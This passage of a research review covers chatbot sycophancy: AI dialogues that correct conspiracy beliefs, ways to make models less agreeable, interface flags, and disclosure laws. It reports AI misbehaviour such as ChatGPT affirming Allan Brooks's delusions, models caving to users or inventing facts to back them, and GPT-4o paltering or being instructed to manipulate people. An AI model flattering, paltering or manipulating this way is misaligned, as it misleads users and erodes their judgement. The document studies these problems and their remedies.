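Corrections also work on older beliefs, though usually only in part. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each of them to explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds, in about eight minutes. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, this lowered belief by 16.8 points in one experiment and 12.3 in the other, about a fifth of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of people dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

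In that first experiment, the researchers found no significant further change in belief after ten days or two months. The effect of a short correction usually fades much more. One possible reason for the difference is that people had argued the matter through and had counterarguments to remember, whereas a reader of a news story has only a sentence saying that something was false.

The effect was smaller for beliefs that people called important to their view of the world. At the highest level of importance it was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Most people's self-image doesn't depend on who shot John F. Kennedy, but the self-image of the woman who left her friend out of the weekend trip depends a good deal on whether she was fair. If the same pattern holds for beliefs like hers, a correction would probably still weaken her belief, but by less than the average.

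### Reasons and bare verdicts

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* comes closest to testing a notice alone. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Some debated their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued from facts. The others chatted with Claude about working from home, and some of them then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

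In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in the days after two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Their weaker correction was a list of 15 checked facts with sources. The table shows the drop in belief compared with an unrelated chat. The figures in the last column are approximate because they come from subtracting one published comparison from another.

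| Belief | Weaker correction | Drop after a dialogue | Drop after the weaker correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | Message calling the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory | 13.1 | about 3.8 |
| Conspiracy theories about the attempt on Trump | List of facts | 7.0 | about 1.4 |
| Conspiracy theories about Kirk's killing | List of facts | 7.5 | about 1.0 |

The bare message had roughly three-tenths of the dialogue's effect. In one respect it was stronger than a chatbot's disclaimer, because it told people that the belief itself was wrong. But these people had their own reasons for the belief, and the message didn't address them. Someone whose belief rests entirely on what an AI said five minutes ago has more reason to drop it after learning that the AI made things up. The woman falls between these two cases, because her belief rests on both her own reasons and the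 chatbot's.

The lists had even less effect, so accurate facts alone aren't enough. In the dialogues, the AI could respond to what each person had said. That might matter because people support the same theory with different claims. Rabb and colleagues found that 60% of the claims made in support of one popular theory came from only one participant each, and a prepared list will miss most of these. But the dialogues were also more absorbing than the lists, and the AI could use facts that weren't on them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

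A better-controlled experiment suggests that evidence is essential. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) varied the debunking conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people. The conversation still worked when the AI was brief, when it offered information without trying to persuade, and when people knew it aimed to change their minds. It stopped working only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

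### When there are few facts to offer

The experiment on the Trump shooting is especially useful for understanding personal quarrels, where evidence is often thin, because almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives at the time. The AI used facts and logic for less of its argument than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It gave more of its argument to how much was still unknown, the quality of sources, and open questions such as what evidence would change the person's mind. Belief still fell by 7 points. After Kirk's killing, the AI had more information and argued much as it did about older theories, and belief fell by about the same amount.

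Costello, Rabb and colleagues observed these tactics but didn't assign them, so nobody knows which ones helped. The researchers suggest the beliefs may have been easier to shift because they were only days old and had little evidence behind them.

People can partly give up an explanation before they have another to replace it. In the Trump experiment, the dialogue made people less sure of the conspiracy even though it did not detectably raise their trust in the official account, probably because there hardly was one. After Kirk's killing, where officials had named a suspect and a motive, the dialogue raised trust in their account by 5.1 points compared with an unrelated chat. The Trump result fits the news-story experiments, in which a replacement explanation helped with one story and made no detectable difference with another.

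### One belief at a time

Correcting a belief doesn't seem to teach people to spot the next false one. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether captioned news pictures were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that argued for the right answer, and then judged new ones alone.

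With the AI's help, people's accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on average. On new items they judged alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They had become worse at recognising fake news, while their accuracy on real news held steady.

The decline is less certain than the lack of improvement. Everyone used the AI, so we can't tell whether people would have done worse by the third session without it, out of boredom for instance. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people talked to the AI, fell by a smaller amount that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the drop.

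Weak evidence suggests that a correction can also change related beliefs. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman appeared. People who had debated the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had made no difference to what people believed about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. Even if the woman learns that she misjudged this friend, she may well believe the chatbot about the next one.

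### Who should do the correcting?

An AI's correction may work about as well when people know it comes from an AI as when they think it comes from an expert. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases, and belief in conspiracy theories fell by a similar amount in both groups.

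Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), which tested 554 people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Compared with an unrelated chat, belief fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were debating an AI, and by 13.8 when they thought they were debating a person. Participants saw the supposed person as more neutral, which may explain the difference.

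However, Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the second group for doubting that they were talking to a human. If none of those people had changed their minds, the group's average would have been only about 9.3 points. The label may matter for health and not for older conspiracy theories, or its effect may be smaller than in the headline figures. In both experiments, a correction still worked when people knew it came from an AI.

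In the experiment on economic misconceptions, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their strongest notice about political bias also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20) and slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general (*d* = −0.10). A disclaimer that lowers trust in chatbots generally may therefore make people less receptive to a chatbot that would have corrected their mistaken beliefs.

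The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, shows what a second source can do. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT convinced him over about 300 hours that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral*, a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that he wrote 90,000 words in the conversation and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

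Futurism reports that Brooks asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion of his ideas more than 50 times, and that when he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied "Not even remotely crazy." Repeated answers like these add little evidence beyond the first, as with an adviser who always says "yes".

Brooks began to doubt the claims when nobody responded to him, according to Michigan Public (2026). He stopped believing them after he took them to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they weren't possible. ChatGPT then admitted that none of it was real, and Brooks was deeply shaken.

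Brooks was already having doubts, so his account can't show that Gemini's answer changed his mind. Gemini also isn't reliably sceptical. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which Gemini and Grok encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT did not. Gemini probably helped Brooks because it had not been used to build the theory with him over three weeks.

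The debriefing experiments suggest that the corrector can be the same model, since GPT-4o successfully corrected GPT-4o in the second one. But the correcting copy had different instructions and could read the first copy's instructions to mislead. When a chatbot agrees too much because of its training, a fresh copy will have the same tendency and will see no instructions that reveal the problem.

### A correction for the quarrel

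To change the woman's mind about the trip, someone would have to answer the specific things the chatbot told her. A mutual friend could show her messages in which the friend she left out had asked what to pack, which would also explain why that friend was hurt. The mutual friend would have heard from the person who was left out, whereas a second chatbot would know only what the woman typed.

The evidence for these features is uneven. Researchers have directly tested whether a correction needs evidence and found that it does. Fitting the evidence to the person's own reasons probably helps, though no experiment here varied that alone. Offering an alternative explanation helps in some cases and seems unnecessary in others. Using a source independent of the first is the least tested feature, and the argument for it is mainly logical, because a source that repeats the user's own account can't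 add anything to it.

Even a good correction would change only part of what she believes, because her judgment that the choice was reasonable will change only as far as it depended on what she assumed about her friend. The facts might also support her judgment. If the messages showed that the friend had said she was busy that weekend, the woman would have good reason to be surer than before, and a banner telling her to doubt the chatbot would have wrongly encouraged her to be less sure.

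## Does making the model less agreeable protect beliefs better?

Making a model less agreeable probably protects beliefs better, but most of the evidence covers chatbots' replies, not what people believe after reading them. Several methods make a model agree less in tests. In one experiment that also measured beliefs, limiting an AI to accurate arguments cut how much it misled people by more than half. In another, a more candid AI made people less sure of their opinions but no more likely to change them.

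### Turning statements into questions

Chatbots agree much less with people who ask than with people who assert. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The researchers rewrote each question as ten statements that asserted or denied the claim with varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two AI graders scored the replies from 0 to 15 for faults such as flattery and avoiding disagreement.

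Replies to questions were hardly sycophantic. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, and they became more sycophantic the surer the user sounded. Statements worded as "I am convinced" also drew more agreement than those worded as "the user is convinced".

The researchers then told the models to turn each statement into a question and answer that instead. In one version, a single model did both. In the other, a separate model rephrased the statement and passed on only the question. The table shows their estimates, converted to odds, relative to answering the original statement.

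| Method | Change in the odds of a more sycophantic score |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to answer "without being sycophantic" | −46% |
| The same model rephrases the statement and answers | −62% |
| A separate model rephrases the statement first | −81% |

The separate model probably helped most because the answering model never saw how sure the user was. However, most replies were only mildly sycophantic to begin with (the median score was 1), and two of the models being tested also graded the replies.

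The messages were also short and each made a single claim, while the woman who left her friend out of the weekend trip would tell the chatbot a whole story. Rephrasing "she wouldn't have enjoyed the trip" as "Would she have enjoyed the trip?" removes the certainty, but the chatbot still has only her account of what happened.

### Instructions and opening words

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that simply telling a model not to be sycophantic helps moderately and can backfire. The study measured how far six models' agreement shifted when the wording of a message pressed for or against the same claim. Telling models to consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite worked much better, bringing the shift close to zero. With the woman's quarrel, the model would consider what it would have said if she had suspected that she was being unfair. A model that ignored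 users completely would also show no shift, but these models still responded to evidence.

Instructions given mid-conversation may wear off. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) told models to "be honest" at the fourth turn of a conversation with a simulated delusional user. The models pushed back, then returned to affirming the user's claims within a few turns. Yet the main model, Claude Haiku 5.5, criticised the same claims correctly when given them on their own. Luthra suspects that the models were following the example of their own earlier replies. The tests were small, but if Luthra is right, an instruction should work better at the start of a chat than as a later reminder.

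Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that Cheng and her team made a model more critical by telling it to begin its output with "wait a minute". A language model writes each word to follow from the ones before it, so a doubtful opening probably makes criticism more likely. The article gives no figures, so it's unclear how this compares with rephrasing.

### Training a model to agree less

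Training can change a model's behavior without the need for an instruction in each conversation. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early success with PaLM, a family of Google models that would endorse a wrong sum if the user did, even when they could identify it as wrong. Further training on artificial examples, designed to teach them that a user's opinion doesn't decide the answer, stopped them from following wrong opinions. The training worked best when the researchers removed claims that the model couldn't identify as true or false, since such examples can hardly teach it to put the truth before the user's opinion.

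Developers can also reward answers that correct the user, but no training method reliably solves the problem. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, cite work showing that even carefully filtered data can produce sycophancy, both when models learn from comparisons between answers and when they learn by imitating examples.

Training can also make a model more sycophantic by accident. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then asked the models factual and medical questions, sometimes adding a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

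On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. So more than half of the added errors appeared even when the user gave no opinion to agree with. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, a warm model might say that coughing during a heart attack "can sometimes provide relief".

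Three of the models were also trained in the same way on blunt, unemotional replies. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the warm models' extra errors probably came from warmth rather than from retraining in general. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm tone alone did not detectably change how people judged a quarrel. The danger may therefore be that training for warmth changes what the model says as well as its tone.

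### Reasoning before answering

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which usually makes them agree with users less. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that six models had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The table shows how often each model then switched to the user's answer.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
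|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in about twice as often with it. All six are old, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

Reasoning can also hide the agreement that remains. When models reasoned their way to the user's wrong answer, they sometimes made calculation errors or invented facts to support it. On questions of opinion, where they gave in more often, they left out the arguments against the user's side. This reasoning was similar to unbiased reasoning in length, sentence structure and emotional tone, so users might not notice the bias. It could even be more persuasive than simple approval, since one-sided facts were what made people's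 political attitudes more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. Feng and colleagues did not test how readers respond to this reasoning.

### What people believe afterwards

The largest change in people's beliefs appeared in research on conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper on the corrective debriefing, describes a third experiment with 818 people. As before, standard GPT-4o argued for or against a theory that each person was unsure about, but this time the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

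Belief rose by 4.8 points out of 100 (interval 2.8 to 6.9) when the AI argued for the theory, compared with 11.9 in the experiment without this instruction. When the AI argued against the theory, belief fell by 11.2 points, about as much as in the earlier experiment. The instruction therefore weakened the misleading case without weakening the correction. By contrast, the notices about political bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made people resist an AI that was right.

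The paper's figures imply that nearly half of the improvement came from conversations in which the AI failed to make the case for the theory. This happened in about 15% of conversations, often because the AI started out in favour but changed its position as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, which implies a rise of about 8 points in the rest, or roughly two-thirds of the earlier effect. (The paper calls this a 67% reduction, but its other figures are consistent only if 67% is the share that remained.)

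The split is approximate, because the AI may have given up on the theories that were hardest to defend. The researchers also compared separate experiments rather than randomly assigning people to an AI with or without the instruction. But the case against the theories worked equally well in both, which makes it less likely that participants in the third experiment were harder to persuade.

True statements still misled people. An automated fact-checker rated the AI's claims an average of 90 out of 100 for accuracy when the AI argued for the theories and 91 when it argued against them. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations supporting a theory, belief in it still rose by 8.2 points. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The Decoder notes that a flattering bot that reported only facts also still put Chandra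 and colleagues' simulated users at risk.

An accuracy rule might stop the woman's chatbot from asserting that her friend wouldn't have enjoyed the trip, but it would still let the chatbot dwell on how difficult the friend had been lately. The rule also hasn't been tested on quarrels. The AI in the experiment was trying to persuade undecided people, while an agreeing AI mostly supports a view the user already holds.

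Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, varied how agreeable the model was by randomly assigning 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly agreeable, and one was told to be strongly agreeable. The fourth, "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Each person discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, and rated their opinion and confidence before and after each chat.

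People changed their opinions about equally often with every version of the AI, but those who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest effects on opinion. Losing confidence isn't necessarily an improvement, because these policies have no agreed right answer to show whether people had been too sure.

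The benefit may depend on whether the AI offers something useful in place of agreement. In the programming experiment by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students repaired far more mistakes with a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions. In the three-week experiment on personal matters, a neutral AI left people about as certain as an agreeing one did. A chatbot that only withholds approval from the woman may do little more for her than a banner would, but one that asks what her friend had known about the trip might lead her to find out.

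### What users lose

People tend to like candid models less. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective AI as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three versions, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they rated the two deliberately agreeable versions no higher than the ordinary one. So a company might lose approval by making its model more candid, but gain none by making it more flattering. According to the summary of Cheng and colleagues' study in *Science*, users' preferences also give developers a reason to keep sycophancy.

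In return, users got a more reliable AI. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. But in a second study, where 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions, the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

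A model that stops flattering people may become cold. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of someone who insists that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply would say that the earth is round and acknowledge the humiliation. Many tests of sycophancy count any such acknowledgement as a fault, so training models to do well on these tests may also make them dismissive.

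Pulipaka and colleagues therefore scored honesty and support separately. In 500 scenarios, eight widely used models talked with simulated users who pressed their case over five messages. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, or to become cold and overbearing when told to put accuracy first. The researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already failed, so failures are probably rarer in ordinary use. But the trade-off between honesty and support matches the complaints about the objective AI.

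A model can also overcorrect by disagreeing with everyone. A chatbot that always finds fault is no more informative than one that always approves, and it could persuade someone who had behaved well to apologise needlessly. Under Pulipaka and colleagues' scoring, a model also fails if it won't change its position when the user produces good evidence. If it turned out that the woman had invited her friend and the friend had declined, the chatbot should take her side.

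Sometimes people need support more than scrutiny. Dubois and colleagues warn that aggressive measures against sycophancy could remove empathy where it is appropriate, and that automatic rephrasing could subtly change what a user meant. Someone who writes "I think I did my best for my father" after his funeral probably doesn't want a balanced assessment of whether that's true.

### How sycophantic current models are

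Developers have made some models less sycophantic since April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, mentions both the withdrawal and a training reward aimed at sycophancy in its reference notes. In the question-rephrasing experiments, GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI's summary of *Ask Don't Tell* suggests targeted training may explain the difference.

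How sycophantic newer models look depends on the test. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. The seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. Models agree far more often on questions about a user's opinions. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini took the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. Some of that agreement must be coincidence, since even the objective version matched the user's view 54.8% of the time.

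Companies' choices explain some of the variation between chatbots. Luke Nicholls of the City University of New York led the test 404 Media describes, which used a simulated delusional user. He told Futurism that reinforcing delusions is "a preventable alignment failure", not something inherent in the technology.

People who use chatbots through consumer apps may get more agreement than researchers usually measure. Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets their own software send messages directly to the model, while consumer apps often add instructions, safety checks and memory of past chats. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same Reddit quarrels to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both the API and the apps. The apps were generally more sycophantic, and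 in the most extreme comparison the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.6 times as high in the app.

Klem and Peters gave each model both sides of the same quarrel separately and counted how often it told both people that they weren't at fault. DeepSeek did this for 82.3% of quarrels through the API but only 43% in its app, although models were generally more sycophantic in apps than through APIs. What a company builds around a model can therefore make it more or less sycophantic. A developer who tests only the bare model could wrongly conclude that training had solved the problem while people using the app still got too much agreement.

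## What can the interface do beyond a label?

An interface can flag replies in which the AI agrees too readily, show the case against the user's view, or refer the user to somebody who knows more. In one experiment, flags on individual replies protected people's beliefs well, but the AI was manipulating people rather than agreeing with them. Nobody appears to have tested how any of these designs affects what people believe after talking to an AI that agrees with them. The laws now in force mostly require a notice that the chatbot isn't human, the measure that has had the least effect in tests.

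The table orders the measures by how much information they add.

| What the interface adds | What the woman who left her friend out might see |
|---|---|
| That this is an AI | This chatbot is AI, not human. |
| That it tends to agree | This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong. |
| That this reply agrees without grounds | Beside "she wouldn't have enjoyed it": Nothing you wrote shows this. |
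| What speaks against her view | Your friend found out from photographs. She may have felt that everyone had agreed to leave her out. |
| What an independent source says | An offer to draft a question to someone else who was on the trip. |

In the banner experiment, neither of the first two clearly changed what people believed about their quarrels. The other three depend on what the woman and the chatbot have written, so they cost more and can be wrong.

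### Flags on individual replies

The strongest result comes from Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice on topics such as managing money, and secretly told the AI to steer each person towards a harmful belief. About half used an ordinary chat window. The rest saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on a small tag marked each reply that used a tactic such as flattery. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant words and explained how they might influence the reader.

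People moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief without the flags and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction (*d* = 0.50). That is more than twice the largest benefit the sycophancy banners could plausibly have had. The flags also changed people's opinion of the AI far more than the banners did, lowering trust in its intentions (*d* = 0.84). This supports the idea that banners fail partly because they barely change what people think of the AI.

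The result may not carry over to agreement, because the AI was promoting beliefs that most participants had doubted at the start, while an agreeing AI supports what the user already thinks. As with the corrective debriefing, participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. Smith and colleagues tested the tags, the explanations and a summary of the whole conversation together, so it's unclear which helped.

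The flags were also unusually accurate, because the AI had to choose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. Ordinary chatbots provide no such record. Two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs.

Excessive agreement is hard to detect too. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, repeating each question 30 times. They kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time, then asked again as a user who preferred the opposite. This added no new information about the topic, so a model that changed its verdict was deferring to the user. Models did this in 5% to 56% of replies, and in 32% of replies about relationships.

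The researchers then trained detectors to recognise these reversals from the reply alone. On GPT models left out of its training, their best method scored a sycophantic reply higher than a sound one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector of that quality might catch 72% of sycophantic replies while wrongly flagging 28% of the others. The GPT models reversed themselves in about 12% of replies, so roughly three in four flags would be false alarms.

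A company could do better by also asking the same model about the trip with the woman's opinion removed, and flagging the reply if the two verdicts differed. Showing her both answers might persuade her more than a flag. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 9 of the 13 cases where its first answer was wrong, but one participant rejected an answer after noticing that ChatGPT was inconsistent. This check would miss cases where the chatbot sides with her just because it has heard only her account.

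Users can't easily do the flagging themselves. In *AI Watchdog*, they flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages, yet followed the AI's lead after such messages 77% of the time.

### Showing the other side

A panel beside the chat could describe how the friend probably saw the weekend. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes several voices that answer at once, such as a skeptic, an optimist and a fact checker. The woman would then have to weigh their answers instead of receiving a verdict. The proposal comes from a review of other research, and the paper calls for studies of how real users respond.

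The review also describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single one did. Adding agents could therefore make the problem worse. If they all run on the same agreeable model and tell the woman that she was reasonable, she may mistake that model's tendency to agree for several independent opinions.

Voices that really disagree look more promising. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate between two sides helped people correct their judgments. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under certain conditions. But those predictions had answers that researchers could check, and a quarrel often doesn't.

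Opposition can also harden people's views. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from political values. Moderates seemed open to persuasion, while people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. This evidence is only suggestive because the researchers inferred it from reading the conversations, but someone who is angry with a friend might react the same way.

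A gentler design has the AI ask questions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an AI guide instructed not to praise or criticise the user's stance, or invent counterarguments merely to challenge it. Such a guide might ask the woman what she would have wanted if her friends had gone away without her. It is less likely to provoke her than a skeptic, but it relies on her to think of the objections.

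### Asking the user to think first

An interface can also make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer. According to the research that *AI Watchdog* reviews, steps like this have reduced reliance on AI more dependably than explanations have, at least in single decisions. But three versions failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *AI Watchdog*'s own experiment, timely warnings reduced compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%, but also requiring people to write a response added no detectable benefit. Compliance with both measures was 63.0%, not significantly below the rate with no warning.

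Committing to a judgment first could backfire with an agreeing AI, because it gives the AI a view to agree with. The interface would need to hide the woman's judgment from the model and show it to her again after the chat. She could then see that she had gone from 60% to 90% sure, and ask herself what she had learned in between. This seems a simple way to help people return to their earlier view, but no experiment on agreeing AI appears to have tried it.

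Another option is to have users examine what a reply takes for granted. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Participants found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed, but this worked less well. Asking both questions was no improvement. If asked to identify assumptions, the woman might notice that the chatbot had only assumed her friend would have had a bad time. But accepting a flawed writing plan is very different from believing that one treated a friend fairly, so the result may not carry over.

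The closest existing test of "consider the opposite" prompts is *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), in which some of the 527 participants had to argue against their own political views in a dialogue with an AI. The study measured attitudes towards opponents, including empathy and intolerance, but not whether participants changed their minds on the issue. No experiment appears to have asked users of an agreeing AI to argue the other person's side.

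### A second opinion

Some users already check for sycophancy by comparing chatbots or giving them deliberately flawed reasoning to see whether they object, as *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) analyses Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. One user reported that ChatGPT defended a mistake until they showed it Gemini's response saying it was wrong. Another asked about a conflict with a colleague, and ChatGPT told them their feelings were "completely justified". The user later concluded that they had read too much into things and that ChatGPT's advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict. These accounts come from people who noticed the problem, so they don't show how often others miss it.

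An interface could automatically fetch a second model's answer. But if that model also tends to side with users, the woman would learn much only from its disagreement.

Offering other sources may not be enough. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of people used at least one fact-checking tool, but those who trusted the chatbot most tended to check its answers by asking it again. Even people with little trust in it judged other sources against the chatbot's answer, because they had seen that answer first. So an outside source might help more if it appeared before the chatbot's answer.

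That source could be a reference page for a question of fact, but it has to be a person for the quarrel, since no website records whether the friend had kept the weekend free. Chatbots that agree with her encourage the feeling that she has already discussed the matter enough. Offering to draft a neutral message to someone else on the trip might also counter that feeling.

### What companies offer

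OpenAI has reminded users to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions since August 2025, and Anthropic introduced a tool in July 2026 for users to reflect on how they use Claude. A break reminder doesn't give the woman any of the information in the table, though it could help if she used the break to call someone. Reflecting on her use might show her how often she brings quarrels to a chatbot, but not whether its answers were sound. Neither company appears to have published findings on how these features affect what users believe.

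No company appears to have told individual users that particular replies to them were sycophantic. OpenAI has made public statements about the GPT-4o update it withdrew, but users can't tell from them which of their own conversations to doubt. Georgetown Law (2025) recommends notifying users directly, with specific examples. The recommendation is modeled on the "Flo notice", which the period-tracking app Flo had to send its users after a 2021 settlement over sharing their health data.

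A notice that quoted the chatbot's remark about the friend and explained that it had no basis would be closer to a correction than to a disclaimer. But it would probably arrive after the woman had repeated the story several times, and the company would have to search private conversations to send it.

### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the main rules and official demands are these:

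| Rule or demand | Status | What it asks for | Information it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | That this is an AI |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | A not-human notice at the start and at least every three hours | That this is an AI |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A not-human notice if the chatbot could mislead a reasonable person; for known minors, reminders at least every three hours that it isn't human and to take a break | That this is an AI |
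| New York's S9051 | Signed in October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | No flattery or sycophancy towards under-18s | None, because it changes the reply |
| Letter from 42 US attorneys general | A request from December 2025, not a law | Warnings about harmful outputs, and direct notice to users who received harmful sycophantic ones | That replies can be harmful, and which ones were |

The two laws on companion chatbots cover products that simulate a relationship, where a reminder that no person is there may matter more than in an ordinary chat. But nearly everyone in the authorship-label experiment already knew they were talking to an AI. New York passed its requirement with the state budget (WSKG, *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors*, 2025). None of the three laws in force requires companies to tell adults that a chatbot may agree too much.

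New York's new law, the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), goes furthest. It bars outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Its definition of a chatbot is broad enough to include general-purpose assistants, but it exempts tools limited to purposes such as customer service. Companies must check users' ages and face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. They also may not use personal matters that a young user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier, so a chatbot couldn't draw on the user's account of a quarrel the next day.

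The law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, and the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed disagreed about which behaviours count. The attorney general can issue more detailed rules. Until then, a company can't be sure whether telling a 15-year-old "that sounds really hard" is allowed. The ban wouldn't protect the woman, assuming she is an adult.

### Should labels be mandatory?

There is a good case for labels even if they don't change beliefs. Users can reasonably expect a company to disclose a known fault in its product, just as patients can expect a doctor to disclose financial interests. The sycophancy warnings also made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel less inclined to return to it, and they cost almost nothing to add. These arguments favour a sycophancy warning over the legally required notice that the chatbot is not human, which had no clear effect on trust or on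 people's inclination to return.

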